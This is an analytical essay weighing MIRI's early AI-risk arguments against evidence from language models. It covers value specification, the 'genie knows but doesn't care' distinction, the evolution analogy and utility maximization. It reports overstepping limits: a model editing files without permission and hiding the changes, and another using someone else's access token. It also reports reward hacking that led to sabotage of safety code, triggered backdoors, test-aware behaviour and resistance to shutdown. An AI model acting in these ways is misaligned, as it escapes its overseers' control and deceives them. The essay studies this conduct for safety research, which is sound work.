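MIRI's defenders say the broom was never a forecast about everyday tasks. In the same discussion, one of them said it illustrated a mathematical puzzle: it is surprisingly hard to define an ordering over states of the world such that maximizing it fills a cauldron without doing serious harm. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's write-ups of the example, has said the hope was to annoy someone into solving the puzzle with equations on a whiteboard. He added that Soares's talk limited the danger to systems good enough at modelling their surroundings.

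Both sides can be right. No one in the dispute claimed that the puzzle had been solved, and developers got useful obedience without solving it. That weakens the case that a solution was necessary, at least for systems at the level of GPT-4. Whether much stronger systems need one depends on the level of capability at which the trouble is supposed to begin, and Barnett pressed Yudkowsky to specify it. He offered two observations that might count against the theory. One was a model as able as the top one percent of people at long tasks on a computer, which generally carries out instructions as intended and lets people switch it off or modify it. The other was shops selling strawberries that are identical cell for cell, made with nanotechnology that AI research helped to develop, while humanity is still alive. Barnett's request was fair, because without a stated level of capability, the expectation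 can't be shown to be wrong before a catastrophe.

### Language understanding came early

The early writers also expected AI capabilities to arrive in a different order. In a remark that Barnett quotes, Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example, before AI could match humans in general science. He said that this changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky has said that in 2012 he would not have picked language models as the way forward, and that GPT-4 was staying in a strange, near-human range for longer than he had pictured.

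The 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky approved of the line about understanding a sentence in English is weaker evidence than it first appears. The commenter who wrote the line was comparing AI with chess. Sixty years earlier, people might have believed that a computer would one day play legal chess but not that it would beat several grandmasters at once, yet getting from one to the other took only a few decades. The commenter doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. As a participant in the later discussion pointed out, this is a forecast about speed, and it would be correct if a superintelligence arrived within a few decades of GPT-4. That forecast is therefore untested, but Bensinger himself says that the expectation that human-level science would come before language was wrong.

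Few other people predicted progress in language models any better. *Language models surprised us* describes a contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, estimated the best model's score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher who reported the forecasts, had expected even slower progress. The miss is therefore weak evidence about MIRI's judgement in particular, but it matters because part of the argument for pessimism rested on the mistaken expectation.

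In a reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter set out a dilemma. A system must understand human values before it can care about them, but a system capable enough to understand them would be lethal if it didn't already care. The early plan was therefore to put the values in first. Language models came to understand human values while they were still too weak to be lethal, so developers can use that understanding in training. They can describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words, look at how the model interprets the description, and correct it over many rounds. The commenter also noted that this doesn't settle what the training produces, because a system might act well for reasons other than caring about human values.

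Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language skills make superintelligence safer. One answer was to make systems reason in written text, which people can read. Yudkowsky partly agreed, calling the central place of language models a small piece of good news because it might let English sentences play an essential part in a machine's thinking. But he thought the rise of deep learning was a much bigger piece of bad news, because nobody can read what happens inside the networks.

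He also doubted that a model's grasp of everyday morality was the right thing to build on. He would rather give a superintelligence values like corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, and low impact on the world. He said that humans don't hold these values, so the training data doesn't contain them. A reply pointed out that humans do write about them, and a model can explain corrigibility at length. But a weaker version of his concern still holds, because a model has far fewer examples of corrigible behaviour to learn from than of ordinary kindness.

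### The "phone a friend" objection

One participant summarized the disagreement as being about how long a message must be to specify human values. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target that nobody will hit by accident, while Barnett thinks a very short piece of code can now point to roughly the right place by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable description of his view.

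One critic objected that writing a short instruction that points to a source of good judgement can't be much of an achievement, because "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. People have always been able to phone a friend or a moral philosopher, and nobody thought this made superintelligence safe.

Defenders of Barnett's view replied that a telephone call fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model. The person on the line is slower and less intelligent than the machine, doesn't know the context of the decision, and couldn't take it all in even if someone explained it. A language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and draw on the same knowledge.

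A model can compare answers far faster than a person can. If a person needs one minute to compare two answers, a million comparisons take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Developers already use models to apply written guidelines during post-training, where asking a person about every answer would be impractical.

Speed doesn't help, however, if the judge can't follow what it is judging. If developers use GPT-4 to supervise a much more capable system, GPT-4 is in roughly the position of the friend on the phone. The reply works best when the judge is as capable as the system it oversees, and perhaps is the same network. But then people are relying on a very capable machine to report its judgement honestly, and Barnett's definition used honest reporting to distinguish a usable function from mere understanding. The objection is therefore too hasty about today's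 models, but it is stronger against the systems MIRI was worried about.

### Relative complexity

A more technical reply in the discussion of Barnett's essay grants that a good model of the world makes it easier for a goal to refer to human values. But the same model contains concepts of everything else, and a goal can refer to those just as easily. The desired goal's complexity therefore matters only relative to that of rival goals.

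A prior that favours short descriptions makes this precise. Let L(g) be the length in bits of the shortest pointer to a goal g, given what the system knows about the world. Suppose the probability that the system ends up with g, before any training examples are considered, is proportional to 2^−L(g). The lengths below are invented.

| Knowledge of the world | Pointer to human values | Pointer to "what raters approve" | Odds in favour of the rival |
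|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 bits | 150 bits | 2^50 to 1 |
| Better model, both pointers 100 bits shorter | 100 bits | 50 bits | 2^50 to 1 |
| Better model that helps human values more | 60 bits | 50 bits | 2^10 to 1 |

2^50 is about 1.1 quadrillion. In the second row, human values have become far easier to point to, but the odds have not changed. The odds improve only when the gap between the two lengths shrinks, and even a 10-bit gap leaves them at about a thousand to one.

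Training examples can overcome a prior like this. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by how much better one goal explains it than the other. If every example on which the two goals disagree favoured human values by ten to one, sixteen of them would outweigh prior odds of 2^50 to one against human values. But the rival goal here is "what raters approve", and the labels come from raters. Both goals explain a correct label equally well, but a label that mistakenly approves a bad answer favours the rival. More ratings of the same kind therefore can't shift the odds towards human values, and careless ones shift them further away. Developers would need labels from a better source, such as later checks on whether the approved answers were true.

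There may also be a great many rival goals. A system with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training because it expects to gain from doing so later. Each such goal may need a longer pointer than human values do, but their probabilities add up. If there were 2^40 of them at 230 bits each (again, invented figures), together they would be about a thousand times as probable as a single 200-bit goal. The person who made this argument found one possibility in language models encouraging: plain prediction may be a simpler goal than human values. He thought it unclear whether prediction is also simpler than the deceptive goals.

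Any of these sums describes a real network only if training selects goals roughly as a random draw with those weights would, regardless of the order in which the network learns things. The network's goal must also be separate enough from its knowledge for a short pointer to pick it out. "Length" needs a definite meaning too, and *Simplicity arguments for scheming* shows why that is a problem. If it means the length of a computer program, it depends on a constant set by the choice of programming language, which people often ignore. A constant of more than 50 bits would be enough to reverse the example above. Length could instead mean something like the number of network weights used to implement the algorithm. At 16 bits per weight, a gap of 50 bits is about three weights in a network that has billions. Nobody can measure a gap that small, so a conclusion that depends on it is weak.

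The prior also gives implausible results if people use it without any data. Another critic observed that if goals were random draws, developers would almost never get a goal they had chosen in advance, even a simple one. A 50-bit goal would come up about once in a quadrillion draws. The problem would already be hopeless, and added complexity would make little difference. In practice, training reliably produces networks that compute extremely complicated functions, such as writing fluent English, because the examples steer it there. The relative-complexity reply is therefore most convincing where the examples fail to separate two goals, as when raters make mistakes. It gives a reason to worry that a model will learn "what raters approve", but not a reliable estimate of the odds.

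### How good the answers have to be

Barnett based his third step on people's experience that GPT-4 generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Yudkowsky was willing to accept, for the sake of argument, that models could answer questions about a story like the one in his essay. But showing that models judge as well as an ordinary person would require comparing a model with a group of people on the same cases, including unfamiliar ones, and checking that the model's verdicts stay the same when the wording changes. Barnett offered no such comparison, although he said he might bet on the outcome of one.

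His fourth step is no easier to measure. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that the major benchmarks measure what an AI can do, but that none measure whether it does what people mean. Its example is a friend asked to get coffee, who will pour a cup or buy one but won't bring back a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although the request ruled out neither. The essay proposes a score for how far an AI departs from such unspoken assumptions. Without something like it, the claim that language models do what users intend rests mostly on the fact that users rarely notice failures, which is decent evidence for common requests but much weaker evidence for rare or high-stakes ones.

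It also matters what GPT-4 was judging. In its most ambitious statement of the problem, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, MIRI asked for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists a similar function among the ingredients it needs for its own research. ARC wants a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores how good a model's outputs are, or perhaps how good states of the world are.

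A language model with fixed weights can fill this role for outputs, since anyone can give it an answer and get a score. To score a state of the world, it has to rely on a description. Barnett acknowledged that GPT-4 gave its judgements in text, and expected later models to handle images and other media as well. But any description leaves things out. "The mother is now a hundred metres from the burning building" sounds good, but it omits that the explosion killed her. A person who wants an honest verdict will mention her death because they already know that it matters. A machine optimizing for a high score has no such reason to mention it, and if it writes the description itself, it can score higher by leaving her death out.

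### Optimizing against a learned judge

The difference between the two standards in Barnett's essay matters when a system searches hard for whatever its judge rates highly. Developers face a version of this problem in the ratings stage of post-training, where they usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version. If they remove the penalty and optimize strongly, the model finds tricks that earn high scores but are unlike anything in the ratings.

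This can happen suddenly, as the mathematics shows. Let p(y) be the earlier model's probability of giving an answer y, r(y) the answer's score, and β the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, then the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

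Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scoring network gives every ordinary answer an 8 but gives one answer in a million a 12 because it contains a worthless trick.

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% |

The scoring network is the same in every row and is wrong about only one answer in a million. A test on typical answers would probably miss that mistake. The network is a good guide when the penalty is strong, but as the penalty weakens, the trained model ends up doing almost nothing but exploiting the mistake. People can be exploited in the same way, as successful frauds show, so matching an ordinary person's judgment would not make a judge safe to optimize against.

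This suggests that the early expectation was partly wrong. It failed as a prediction that nobody could get a usable function for everyday human judgement until it was too late to help. MIRI's stronger requirement was a function that stays accurate however hard a superintelligence optimizes it. Language models haven't met that requirement, and the behaviour of scoring networks gives some reason to doubt that a model trained on approval would.

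Barnett is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about closing the gap. He argues that evaluating an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that developers can use tools with no goals of their own to check and monitor a stronger system. They can also find a trick, label it as bad and retrain the scoring network. If that removes the trick in the example and the next one appears in only one answer in a hundred million, the share of bad answers falls from 90% to about 8% at a penalty of 0.25, but is still 83% at a lower penalty of 0.2. Each repair lets developers optimize a little harder before the next failure, so Barnett's hope depends on developers finding tricks faster than increasingly capable models do.

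## Whether a model that understands human values acts on them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that the hard part is getting a system to prefer what people approve of, not predicting it. People can certainly understand values without holding them, since a confidence trickster needs an excellent understanding of honesty and trust. The defence of the early view therefore depends on how likely a language model is to do the same, and on whether anyone could detect it.

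### The genie of 2013

The slogan for this distinction comes from Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". The essay answered Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, and so would never become dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, but argued that by then it would already have the flawed goal they gave the seed AI. They could not ask the superintelligence what code to start with, because it would not exist yet.

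Someone would have to code the natural remedy, an instruction to do what people mean, too. Bensinger also objected that working out what people mean might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and that interpreting any human sentence might already require a theory of human preferences, in which case the approach would save no work. He added that a system could understand its instructions and still carry them out in ways that ignored the speaker's unstated aims.

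Language models have largely resolved the worries about meaning. Developers gave networks a general grasp of English by training them to predict text, without a theory of meaning and well before superintelligence. The worry about unstated aims is still unresolved.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett interprets this genie as obeying its written goal too faithfully. One commenter concluded from this that the essay assumes a hand-coded utility function and so doesn't apply to language models at all. A language model is trained toward whatever earns a good score, and the network picks up dispositions in the process. The corresponding failure would be a system that has learned what training rewarded but pursues something else.

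A cleaning robot shows the difference. In the failure Bensinger describes, the programmers write "no visible dirt" and the robot sweeps everything under the rug. In the later version, the programmers reward floors that are actually clean, but the robot comes to like vacuuming because vacuuming always went together with clean floors in training. It will keep vacuuming a spotless room. The slogan fits both robots, but the argument that people are bad at writing down what they want gives a reason to expect only the first failure.

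MIRI's defenders have therefore reframed the claim. In a remark Barnett quotes, Soares says he has long thought most of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. That position needs an argument about how training shapes goals. Bensinger begins to make one in his essay, observing that it is easy to reward a machine for being smarter but hard to reward it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

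### Errors of belief and errors of value

The fullest statement of this asymmetry is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022. In outline:

1. Questions about how the world works have a single answer, or a small family of answers.
2. A wrong answer leads to bad predictions on many different tasks, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards the right one.
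3. Many different goals are internally consistent, and a wrong one need not cost the system anything on the cases that training covers.
4. When a system becomes capable enough to act far outside its training, its skills will therefore carry over and its good behaviour may not.

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Bensinger illustrated the third step with developers who want an AI to play Atari games and also to want to fill the universe with diamond. Getting better at one game tends to make the AI better at others, but no amount of practice makes it care more about diamond. If training gives it a fondness for carbon atoms, nothing turns that into a fondness for diamond. And if its real goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds and that pleasing them will help, it will make as many diamonds as an AI that really wants them.

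A critic had already pointed out that developers can penalise bad conduct as heavily as false beliefs, and he applied the same point to the carbon atoms example. A model that has learned "don't lie" will be penalised on examples where a lie saves someone from murderers, so the feedback corrects subtler errors as the model improves, much as a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. This is a fair answer about half-learned values, but it doesn't address the system whose goal is digits of pi, because that system makes no mistakes for the feedback to correct.

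The asymmetry is less tidy than the four steps suggest. Two networks that give the same outputs in every training situation receive the same average penalty, so the training signal doesn't favour either one, whether they differ in their goals or in their beliefs. For example, a network with the belief that all bridges hold ten tonnes will score the same as one with that belief only about the bridges in its training data.

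False beliefs and wrong goals differ in whether an agent has a reason to correct them later. An agent with a false belief about bridges will sooner or later see one collapse, and it has a reason to change its mind because the truth about bridges is useful for nearly any goal. An agent with the wrong goal gets no similar evidence that its goal is wrong, and by instrumental convergence it has a reason to protect that goal. This difference is therefore strongest for a system that already pursues goals and keeps learning on its own, and much weaker for a network whose weights stay fixed until its developers retrain it.

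The argument also assumes that knowledge and motivation are separate parts. In the scoring networks that developers use in post-training, they overlap heavily. Developers commonly build such a network by taking the language model and adding one layer that outputs a single number. If h(x, y) is the list of numbers in which the network summarises a request x and an answer y, the score is w · h(x, y), and training adjusts both w and the rest of the network. Whatever the model knows about cruelty or fraud is already in h, where the added layer can use it. Another participant in the discussion compared this with childhood, in which people learn to predict how others will react to what they do and then let those predictions guide them. This doesn't prove that the finished model uses its knowledge in the same way, but it makes turning knowledge into preference look easier than Yudkowsky suggested.

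### The case of natural selection

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from biology. For millions of years, natural selection optimized human ancestors only for inclusive fitness, the number of copies of their genes they passed on, including copies passed on by relatives. Yet people can understand inclusive fitness without trying to maximize it, as Soares's example of contraceptives showed. Very few rich men, for instance, spend their fortunes on having as many children as possible through sperm banks.

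MIRI regards human evolution as the only known case in which an optimization process produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence did not end up pursuing the process's target, fitness. MIRI argues that human behaviour stayed roughly in line with fitness through the invention of farming, then diverged from it when technology advanced in a rapid burst, and that an AI might similarly look well behaved until late in its development. Yudkowsky predicted that readers would find reasons to discount the example, and told them to be suspicious of those reasons.

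Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, has offered several. He divides learning into levels:

| What the level does | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Holds the results of learning | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies them to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations, the temporary numbers the network computes for each input |

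Evolution acts on the top row, whereas training a language model changes the middle one directly. A human genome has about three billion letters and a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, or roughly thirty thousand for every letter, so genes can't spell out what an adult will value. Moreover, as Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises, each generation takes what it has learned to the grave. All that selection does is slightly change the mix of inherited traits in the next one. (The "sharp left turn" is the moment when a system's capabilities suddenly carry over to new areas and its alignment doesn't. The claim that all learning is lost at death is too strong for humans, who have teachers, and for some other animals.)

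He therefore argues that modern people are a poor analogy for a trained system meeting new situations. Each modern brain learns from scratch in a modern environment, unlike a Stone Age adult released into a city. This is like training a second network on different data, and two such networks will differ more than one network does between training and use.

Pope's most damaging objection is that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution couldn't attach a reward to it. Evolution could only reward things like sweetness and sex, with no guarantee that these would keep lining up with fitness. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when you control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. A language model does have concepts of human values during training, so the reason the human case went wrong doesn't apply.

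Pope also gives a simple explanation for Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which people love although their ancestors never encountered it. Someone eats ice cream, the experience sets off reward circuits that evolved for sugar and fat, and the person wants more. Pope concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from a learned scoring network whose quirks nobody knows. If a model's raters have a weakness for flattery, the model will learn to flatter, and explaining this doesn't require an analogy to human evolution.

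*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in excluding evolution from the argument altogether. If a case stopped counting as evidence whenever somebody could explain its mechanism, most arguments from comparable cases would have to go. That seems right, but explaining why something happened does make it a weaker warning about cases where the cause is absent. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a broad analogy might have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but observations of trained AIs should now outweigh it. By comparison, most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from that fact while ignoring reports from the war itself. This is hard to dispute for existing models, but the analogy keeps some weight for a superintelligence because there are no observations of one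 yet.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, is more like animal breeding than natural selection when developers train a model for a chosen task. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies on the comparison with natural selection to argue that training won't produce the goals developers want. Breeders, however, know what they want, look at the results and adjust. Dogs are generally friendly to people, which is encouraging. But breeders also get the traits they select for at the expense of those they neglect, as with pugs, which were bred for flat faces and often have trouble breathing.

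The original analogy fits somewhat better now that models reason at length in writing. They can work out ideas during a task that disappear when it ends, much as a person's learning disappears at death, so training shapes a process that does some learning of its own. If a model reached new conclusions about its aims halfway through a long task, in a kind of situation that training never covered, it would resemble the human case more closely than Pope's table allows. Still, the analogy is now weak evidence. It shows that a mind can understand the target of the process that made it without adopting that target, but it is little help in estimating how often this will happen when the mind had the concept from the start.

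### Motives built from human concepts

Carlsmith argues that pretraining on human writing forces a model to represent helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. He accepts that a model can represent these concepts without being motivated by them. But because the concepts are already there when developers begin to shape its behaviour, he thinks its motives are more likely to be built from them.

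One way to picture training is as a search for small changes that improve many answers at once. If the network already distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones, strengthening the influence of that distinction is a small change with wide benefits. Creating a strange new drive that happens to produce honest answers would take a larger change. Yudkowsky claims the opposite in his list, that the first solutions training finds will do well on the target without adopting it as a goal. The disagreement is about what training finds first, which experiments can investigate.

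In a remark at the end of Barnett's essay, Soares conceded that one possible argument for the pessimistic view would not always apply. That argument involves an AI that grew from a mathematically simple seed with very little exposure to people, so humanity is completely foreign to it.

Carlsmith also draws on experience with existing models. Fairly basic post-training has produced good behaviour that carries over to many new situations, though not perfectly. Researchers often find representations inside the networks that people can recognise, although he notes that researchers are more likely to notice and report these. He also points out that the misbehaviour seen by late 2025 mostly served goals that people can understand. Models deceived their users or resisted shutdown to be helpful, prevent harm, finish the task or play a character, and perhaps sometimes to survive. He hadn't seen a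 convincing case of a model going rogue to pursue a bizarre long-term aim.

He does not find this entirely reassuring. He thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current models would show their motives to be strange, and some of the models' private reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, have published strikes him as the product of an alien mind. He disclosed that he was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote this. His argument supports the view that human-like motives are a real possibility, and more likely in a language model than in a seed AI. Those motives might not be good, because human writing also contains concepts of fraud, revenge and tyranny, and a model learns those just as early.

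### What would count as evidence

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant questioned the claim that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences. The participant asked what people who say this know about the inside of the network that would make them more likely to say it if it were true than if it were false. This is the most serious objection to the defence, because no one replied with an experiment.

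One sceptic said he would accept that a complete computer emulation of a human brain had values, and that anything else would probably need roughly human-level ability to have them. The first criterion doesn't help with language models. He also argued that GPT-4 had little room for motives to affect its answers. Whether it answers a dangerous request depends largely on whether its first word is "Sorry" or "Here", so any motive has to act in a single pass through the network, whereas a person can weigh the stakes, reconsider and check the answer before giving it. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it is much weaker now that models reason at length before they answer.

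Another participant accepted that current models care about people's preferences but questioned whether they care robustly. A robust value would not compete with other concerns such as accurate prediction, would extend correctly to new cases, and would survive heavy optimization. He proposed a test that would change his mind, which was whether developers could make a model that users can't talk out of its rules, without relying on separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

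One workable general standard is that a system holds a value, rather than imitating it, to the extent that its understanding of the value guides its choices in unfamiliar situations, when acting on it means giving something up, and when the system has no reason to think anyone is checking. Researchers can test for this by observing behaviour. They can also strengthen or suppress the part of the network that represents a value such as honesty, and check whether the system's behaviour changes across unrelated tasks.

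MIRI's reply is that a misaligned system might behave well to fool its testers. In 2013 a commenter on Bensinger's essay made the same point about an AI trained with a reward button. The AI would work well while it was weaker than people, and would later have a motive to claim that the button had made it moral. This could happen, but if the theory predicts good behaviour from both aligned and misaligned systems, then good behaviour isn't evidence for either, and the theory's defenders need a further argument before they can treat bad behaviour as confirmation.

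Carlsmith also complains that pessimists often cite strange or hostile outputs as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of those outputs as evidence that it is easy. Probability theory supports him, because if seeing such outputs is evidence of difficulty, not seeing them must be evidence of ease, though the two can differ in strength. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a value or to be imitating it, and that 5% of models with the value and 30% of imitators fail a stress test (the figures are invented). Failing raises the probability of imitation from 50% to 86%, while passing lowers it only to 42%. Someone who designs such tests should therefore count a pass as evidence that the model has the value, but can reasonably be alarmed by a failure and only mildly reassured by a pass.

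### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) describes an informative experiment that came about by accident. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without disclosing it. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were plainly misaligned. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for notorious tyrants and dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

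In one control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples stayed well behaved, so the code itself did not cause the bad behavior in the main experiment. The model seems to have picked up on a very human distinction between helping a student and quietly harming a customer.

In another variation, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and behaved normally without it. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong. The result shows that a network can hold two quite different sets of dispositions, and that ordinary questions may reveal only one of them. It doesn't show that such triggers arise naturally,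 because the researchers planted this one.

Later work has made the effect easier to produce and to explain. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a network's activations before and after the harmful training. The activation pattern that best explained the change is normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

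In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used a setup closer to real training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Ordinary safety training then made it polite in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as readily, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

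These results fairly strongly support Carlsmith's view of what motives are made of. The same conduct led to different characters depending on whether it counted as wrongdoing, and the model's dispositions changed together in combinations familiar from human characters. The results also count against Bensinger's claim that having part of human values creates no pull towards the rest. Soon after the first paper appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far because it suggested that good things were becoming tangled together inside the network.

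The same experiments favour the pessimists, though less strongly, on whether good values are secure. Training on a few thousand coding examples undid much of OpenAI's work on GPT-4o's behaviour. A person of firm principles who took a job writing shoddy software would probably not come to admire tyrants. But nobody can adjust every connection in a person's brain, and training on a few hundred more examples reversed the damage. The conversational politeness of Anthropic's cheating model is more troubling. Training corrected the behaviour that was visible during training and left the rest, which is close to what MIRI's argument describes.

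### Ordinary use and stress

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and known faults, has evidence for both sides of the dispute. By nearly every measure available to it, Anthropic judged the model to be the best aligned it had made. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable system with more freedom can do more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

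On one of those occasions, an early version found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations in episodes of this kind and found patterns associated with concealment. This is the closest recorded case to a genie that knows and doesn't care, because the model apparently represented what it was doing as something to hide and did it anyway. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a milder case in which the model lacked the credentials for a task and used an access token that it had reason to know belonged to someone else.

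In both incidents, a model overrode a rule it understood, which is evidence against the idea that understanding human values is enough to make a model act on them. The incidents are weak evidence for alien goals, because each model was trying to finish its assigned task, and a diligent but unscrupulous employee might have done the same. Such incidents are also rare, and the companies that report them choose what to look for, so the reported rates are weak evidence either way.

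Good test results are weaker evidence because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when it suppressed internal patterns that seemed to accompany the suspicion of being tested. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the tests, as one would expect of an imitator, but most of it did not. Everyday use avoids much of this problem, because a model helping someone with a spreadsheet has little reason to suspect a test. But it also has little to gain by misbehaving, so even years of good behaviour on such tasks are only modest evidence about what a much more capable model would do with a real chance to take control.

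## Why advanced systems were expected to maximize a utility function

What a much more capable model would do with a real chance to take control depends on how far it would push its goals. The early writers feared it would push them without limit, because they expected an advanced system to maximize a utility function. That expectation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- The design claim is that the system contains a utility function and searches for the action with the highest expected score on it.
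- The description claim is that the system chooses as a maximizer of some utility function would, whatever happens inside it.
- The pressure claim is that training, competition or self-improvement pushes systems towards maximizing, whatever they were like at the start.

A utility function can describe an agent's choices even if the agent was not designed to use one. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he buys a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 but refuses dialysis machines that save three lives for $100,000 each, he could save more people with the same money. So if he is doing as well as he can, some price per life must fit his decisions, at least for options small enough to fit his budget. More than one price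 may fit. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well. Robert himself might find it obscene to put a price on a life and never think of a number.

### Which writers made which claim

Omohundro made all three claims. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he held that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, one he took from John von Neumann's work in economics. His 2008 talk started from the description claim that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. He then argued for the pressure claim. Business rivals and competing species punish only the kinds of irrational behaviour they have already found a way to exploit, but a self-improving AI would look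 for every weakness in itself and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Last, he argued for the design claim, reasoning that a system that expects to rewrite itself many times will have reason to keep a clear record of its goals to pass on.

That last step is the weakest, since Robert is consistent without a written price. Omohundro's argument for this step applies only to systems that substantially redesign themselves.

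Bostrom made a weaker claim. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* presents a utility function as one formal way to specify how a machine should decide, and his instrumental convergence thesis requires only an agent that has final goals and is good at finding ways to achieve them. But some of his best-known examples rely on explicit maximization. In one that AI Frontiers retells, an AI has the modest goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, keeps recounting them, and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately.

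Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 1 to success and 0 to everything else. If a recount raises its confidence that it has succeeded from 99.9% to 99.99%, expected utility rises by 0.0009. Nothing else affects its utility, so the agent would sacrifice anything else for that gain. A person would stop counting because they have other things to do, and a utility function that described the person's choices would include those other things.

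Yudkowsky's 2017 essay mainly defends the description claim. He wrote that he had shown only how Robert's outward behaviour looks, not that any particular price exists in his head. He was still more cautious about a superintelligence. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so the machine may well make mistakes, but it would look consistent to us because people would not be clever enough to spot them. This claim is about what people could detect, so we can infer little from it about the machine's design.

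### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system, whatever its design, will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to self-improve, which arises because a better algorithm helps with every later decision. He doubted that designers could block this drive. If they gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and modify that layer instead.

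Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a system will protect its goals from change. A utility function could reward changes to its own stored value, though nobody is likely to build one that does. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and show this desire to its opponents to deter them.

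The drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources don't depend on the design claim. Any system that chooses actions for their effect on some lasting goal has a reason to keep running, whether or not the goal is a separate piece of code. The design matters more for what Omohundro called wireheading, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. If a chess robot's utility function counts the number stored in its "games won" register, the robot can increase that number without playing. Changing the register gains it nothing if the function refers to actual games.

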